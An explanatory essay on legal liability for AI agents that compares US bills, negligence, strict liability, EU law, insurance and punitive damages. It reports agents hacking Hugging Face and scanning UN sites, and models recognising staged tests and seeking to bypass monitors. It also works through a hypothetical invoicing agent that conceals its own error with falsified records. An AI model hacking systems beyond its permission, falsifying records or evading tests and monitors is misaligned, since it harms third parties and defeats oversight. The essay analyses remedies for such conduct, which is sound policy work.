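Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation and lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that intent is hard to prove when a company did not know what its agent was doing.

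The Hawley-Murphy bill would base liability on a company's own conduct. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator, the business that runs the agent, would be liable if it knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

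At a hearing the day before, Hawley pushed for strict developer liability, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Strict liability means that a company pays for harm however careful it was. His bill is closer to negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless, because a developer could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. A developer could also argue that it had no reason to know the agent could hack, but few frontier developers could do so convincingly. OpenAI, for example, was measuring that ability when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The words "had reason to know" are also useful because they would prevent a developer from escaping liability just by never testing.

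The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would let them seek damages (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Harm to third parties is an externality. The owners of Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI, so they could not have protected themselves by negotiating better terms or choosing another supplier. The draft's effect on developers' decisions depends mostly on whether claimants would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

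Crowell & Moring describes both bills as giving people grounds to sue over hacking. That description would cover a scheming agent that broke into another company's servers, but probably not one that falsified its own user's records without breaking into any system.

### A duty of care

Broader proposals would give developers a duty of care, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent many kinds of harm. CNA reported that one proposal under discussion in the Senate in September would let the Secretary of Commerce ask companies for evidence of their precautions. The Secretary could ask before anyone was hurt, whereas a court in an ordinary negligence case examines precautions only afterward. Developers would therefore have a reason to run tests and keep the results.

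Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, combines a duty of care with several ways to sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty as grounds. Claimants could recover for financial and reputational harm as well as injury and property damage. The draft would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a company's liability.

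The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use), according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's text. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that states could keep stronger protections.

What counts as reasonable care against scheming is unclear. If every leading developer runs staged tests that its models often recognise, a court or a Secretary might accept such tests as reasonable because they are common practice.

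### Why make companies pay

Hawley told the hearing that if developers knew they would have to pay for what their agents did, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention to the development and training" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). In the worked example, testing becomes worthwhile for a developer when its loss reaches 600. If liability made the developer bear the whole loss, it would face 5,200 (its own 200 plus other people's 5,000), so testing would be worthwhile.

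Economists like liability because the government does not have to know which precaution works. Suppose harm would cost a developer 1,000 and the risk of it is 3 per cent. The developer can either run a staged test or read its agents' logs closely, and each costs 12. The test cuts the risk only to 2 per cent, because the model often detects that it is being tested, while reading the logs cuts it to 1 per cent. The test would reduce the developer's expected loss by 10 and reading the logs would reduce it by 20, so the developer reads the logs. A regulator who required the staged test would have chosen the worse precaution and might never find out.

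This argument is strongest for strict liability. Under negligence, a court has to decide which precautions were reasonable, so it needs much of the knowledge that the regulator lacked. A developer that ran the customary test might pay nothing after an accident, and would then have little reason to look for a better test. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whether or not it had run the test. Strict liability would also give a careful developer a reason to keep a model out of jobs where the remaining risk is high.

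Strict liability can keep useful models off the market. A developer that pays for every accident but collects only part of the benefit from a medical discovery may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for only some AI harms and lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

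### One claim under two rules

Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to send its invoices. In the first week, the agent mistakenly undercharges some customers by a total of $25,000. It notices the error, but instead of reporting it, the agent enters false adjustments to make the totals match, and the undercharging continues. After twelve weeks, the wholesaler has lost $300,000 that it cannot recover. The concealment caused $275,000 of that loss, which is everything after the first week.

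To win a negligence claim, a claimant generally has to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith 2026, *Panel*). The wholesaler may fail to show the first of these, a duty of care, because American courts often leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law. Dickinson Wright also reports that one of the biggest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Blackburn's draft would help with both problems.

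If the case goes ahead, the wholesaler must show that the developer was careless. A developer that ran 1,000 staged tests and saw no false reports would look careful, even if the model had recognised most of them as tests.

Causation is harder still to prove. The wholesaler must show that the agent caused the loss, using records the agent has altered, and then that proper care would have prevented the loss. Courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. If a proper test would have caught the behaviour only 40 per cent of the time, the wholesaler loses, even if the developer ran no tests at all. A developer whose model is very good at concealment therefore has a better defence, because it can argue that no reasonable test would have found the fault.

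The developer can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the false entries. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI and others have published cases of models hiding mistakes. Courts also usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not every detail. Evidence from the developer's own tests would strengthen the wholesaler's case. Without such tests, the wholesaler would have to rely on what a careful developer ought to have known.

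**Strict liability** in its purest form removes the argument about whether the developer was careful. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* compares it to the rule that a tiger's owner pays if the tiger escapes and bites someone, whatever precautions the owner took. The wholesaler would need to prove only that the agent caused its loss. Under American product liability law, the wholesaler would also have to show that the model was defective. For a faulty design, many courts require proof that a reasonable alternative existed, which brings back much of the argument about what the developer should have done.

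| What the wholesaler has to prove | Negligence | Product liability for a design defect | Pure strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent caused the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer was careless | Yes | Not directly | No |
| The model was defective | No | Yes | No |
| Better care or a better design would have prevented the loss | Yes | Often | No |
| This kind of harm was foreseeable | Yes | Often | Much less important |

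Concealment remains a problem in the first row under every rule. A court could reduce the problem by presuming that the agent caused the loss whenever the records show signs of tampering, unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer would then have a reason to keep logs that its agents cannot edit.

According to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*, California's AB 316 already bars companies from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A company can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that the company took ordinary care.

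Another approach would treat the agent like an employee. Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, so if a clerk had falsified the invoices, his employer would have to pay even if it had supervised him well. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to agents. But the rule has an exception for employees who pursue purely personal aims, and it might cover an agent with a hidden aim of its own. If lawmakers adopted the rule for AI, they would need to leave that exception out.

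### The same claim in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the negligence standard but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI still have to rely on contracts and on negligence law, which varies by country.

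The new Product Liability Directive remains in place. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it classifies software and AI as products, with strict liability for defects (*Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*). It applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

The directive handles concealment better than American law does. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove them.

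The directive would not help the wholesaler recover the $300,000 it lost on its invoices, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they do not use for work. Someone whose agent deleted the family photographs and hid the deletion might recover the cost of restoring them.

Developers also keep a defence that seems well suited to scheming cases. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Courts must consider all the knowledge available, not just what the company chose to find out, so a developer could not rely on its own failure to test. It could still argue that no existing test would have detected scheming in that particular model. The duty to disclose is also limited to evidence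 that the company has, so a developer that kept few logs would have few to hand over.

### The first lawsuits

By early November, the break-in at Hugging Face and related incidents had led to at least two suits against OpenAI. California's attorney general later brought his own. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, and argues that OpenAI cannot avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI defends itself by pointing to the technical report it published and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model. Voluntary restraint may therefore help in court, which would slightly lower its net cost.

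Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. He wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. His complaint alleges that by late September developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of their products misbehaving, including by "seeking to bypass monitors".

The agents' other targets may find it harder to claim damages. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activities. Reports describe more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website, but a scan that does no damage may cost its target less than the $5,000 in losses that federal hacking law requires for a claim. Many small losses can add up to serious harm without giving any one target a reason to sue.

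Prosecutors also have difficulty proving criminal intent. Speakers on the panel that Keith describes warned against assuming that a developer had such intent just because its agent broke the law. If the agent was scheming, the developer by definition did not intend the agent's actions. The Hawley–Murphy bill relies on recklessness or a failure to install safeguards because these are easier to prove.

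### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it has. In the worked example, a developer with only 400 to lose treats a bill for 5,200 as a bill for 400. Testing would save it 2 per cent of 400, or 8, but would cost 12, so it skips the test. It would still skip the test if the damages doubled to 10,400.

OpenAI and Anthropic can afford far larger claims than this suggests. A billion-dollar disaster would cost either company only a small part of its value. But American transport regulators value a life saved at about 13 million dollars. At that rate, some 96,000 deaths would exhaust the 1.25 trillion dollars at which investors were valuing OpenAI in November, and the company would be worth much less after such a disaster. Beyond that point, further deaths would cost the company nothing, and a start-up would reach that point after far fewer deaths.

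Liability also works only if someone can sue and a court can hear the case. A catastrophe that killed most people or destroyed the government would leave neither. People also wouldn't sue over successful sabotage that they mistook for bad luck. If only half of all harm is traced to the model that caused it, a developer facing a bill of 1,000 would pay 500 on average, which is less than the 600 in expected liability needed to make it test.

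Prison is one penalty that does not depend on a company's wealth. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". That might deter an executive whose company could not afford to pay damages. But prosecutors would still have to prove what the executive knew, which may give executives a reason to avoid asking about problems.

### Compulsory insurance

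A law could require developers to insure for more than they could pay. Suppose the developer with 400 must buy cover for the full 5,200, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is 156 for an untested model and 52 for a tested one. Testing now saves 104, so the developer tests. If both developers test, each expects 60 from sales and keeps 8 after paying the premium. If the model can recognise the test, testing reduces the risk only to 2 per cent, the premium is 104, and the launch would lose money. On these figures that is the right result, because the launch's expected damage exceeds its expected earnings.

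All of this depends on whether the insurer can tell a good test from a poor one. If it cannot, it will charge the same for both, and an insured developer will have even less reason to test than an uninsured one. The actuary James Li points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents are especially hard to assess because they leave a limited audit trail and behave unpredictably. A hidden fault in one popular model could also harm thousands of customers at once, and insurers prefer risks that are independent of each other.

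Some insurers have become less willing to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions predate the July break-in, so they reflect a more general worry about AI. A law that made cover compulsory while insurers were refusing to sell it would effectively ban new models, unless the government provided the cover.

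Keith's panel discussed the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, as a model. Each nuclear operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator must contribute to a shared fund. A similar fund for AI would make each developer help pay for its rivals' disasters, which would give developers a reason to check one another's tests, although an agreement to delay releases could raise the antitrust problem again. Price-Anderson also caps what the industry pays. Any cap would leave the public with the largest losses, which ordinary liability already fails to cover.

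### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a harm that a company can pay for, and the same failure could have caused one that it could not, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but under Weil's proposal the company would owe them without either.

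Suppose a certain kind of concealed sabotage does $2 million of damage each time, and one in every 1,000 cases is expected to become a catastrophe costing $50 billion. Each small case then carries an expected catastrophic loss of $50 million. If courts added this to the $2 million, the developers responsible would pay for the catastrophe in instalments, while they could still afford it.

The figure of one in 1,000 would be an estimate. If the true figure were one in 10,000, the court would charge ten times too much, and experts disagree about the risk from scheming by more than a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In this example they are 25 times the compensation, so the proposal might work only for near misses that themselves did considerable damage.

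The proposal also depends on small accidents giving warning of large ones. This is plausible for agents that break out of their test environments, since each escape could have gone further. But a model that behaved well until it could do great damage would cause no near misses, and its developer would owe nothing until the damage was done. Weil's rule would therefore work best against clumsy scheming. It might still help with competent scheming if developers responded by studying why their models deceive people at all.

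### Protection for companies that test

Strict liability would weaken companies' incentive to avoid looking for faults. If a company has to pay regardless of what it knew, a claimant has much less use for a report proving that it knew about a fault. The report might still help to establish causation or justify punitive damages, so the incentive would not disappear.

Lawmakers could also reduce damages for companies that test their models and report what they find, but the size of the reduction matters. Suppose an untested model has a 3 per cent chance of causing harm that would cost its developer 1,000, an expected loss of 30. A thorough test costs 12 and cuts the risk to 1 per cent. A superficial test costs 3 and leaves the risk unchanged.

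| Damages after any test | Total expected cost with a thorough test | Total expected cost with a superficial test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no reduction) | 22 | 33 |
| 800 | 20 | 27 |
| 300 | 15 | 12 |

A modest reduction in liability leaves the thorough test as the developer's cheapest choice, but with a large one the developer does better to run the superficial test and claim the reduction. A court could prevent this only if it could recognise a superficial test. California's SB 813 avoids the problem by offering developers very little protection, since an approved audit is relevant to a case but does not decide it. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for more research into combining different approaches to liability for agents. A modest reduction would fit well with strict liability and compulsory insurance, because the developer would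 remain liable for most of the damages and the insurer would have its own reasons to check how good the test was.
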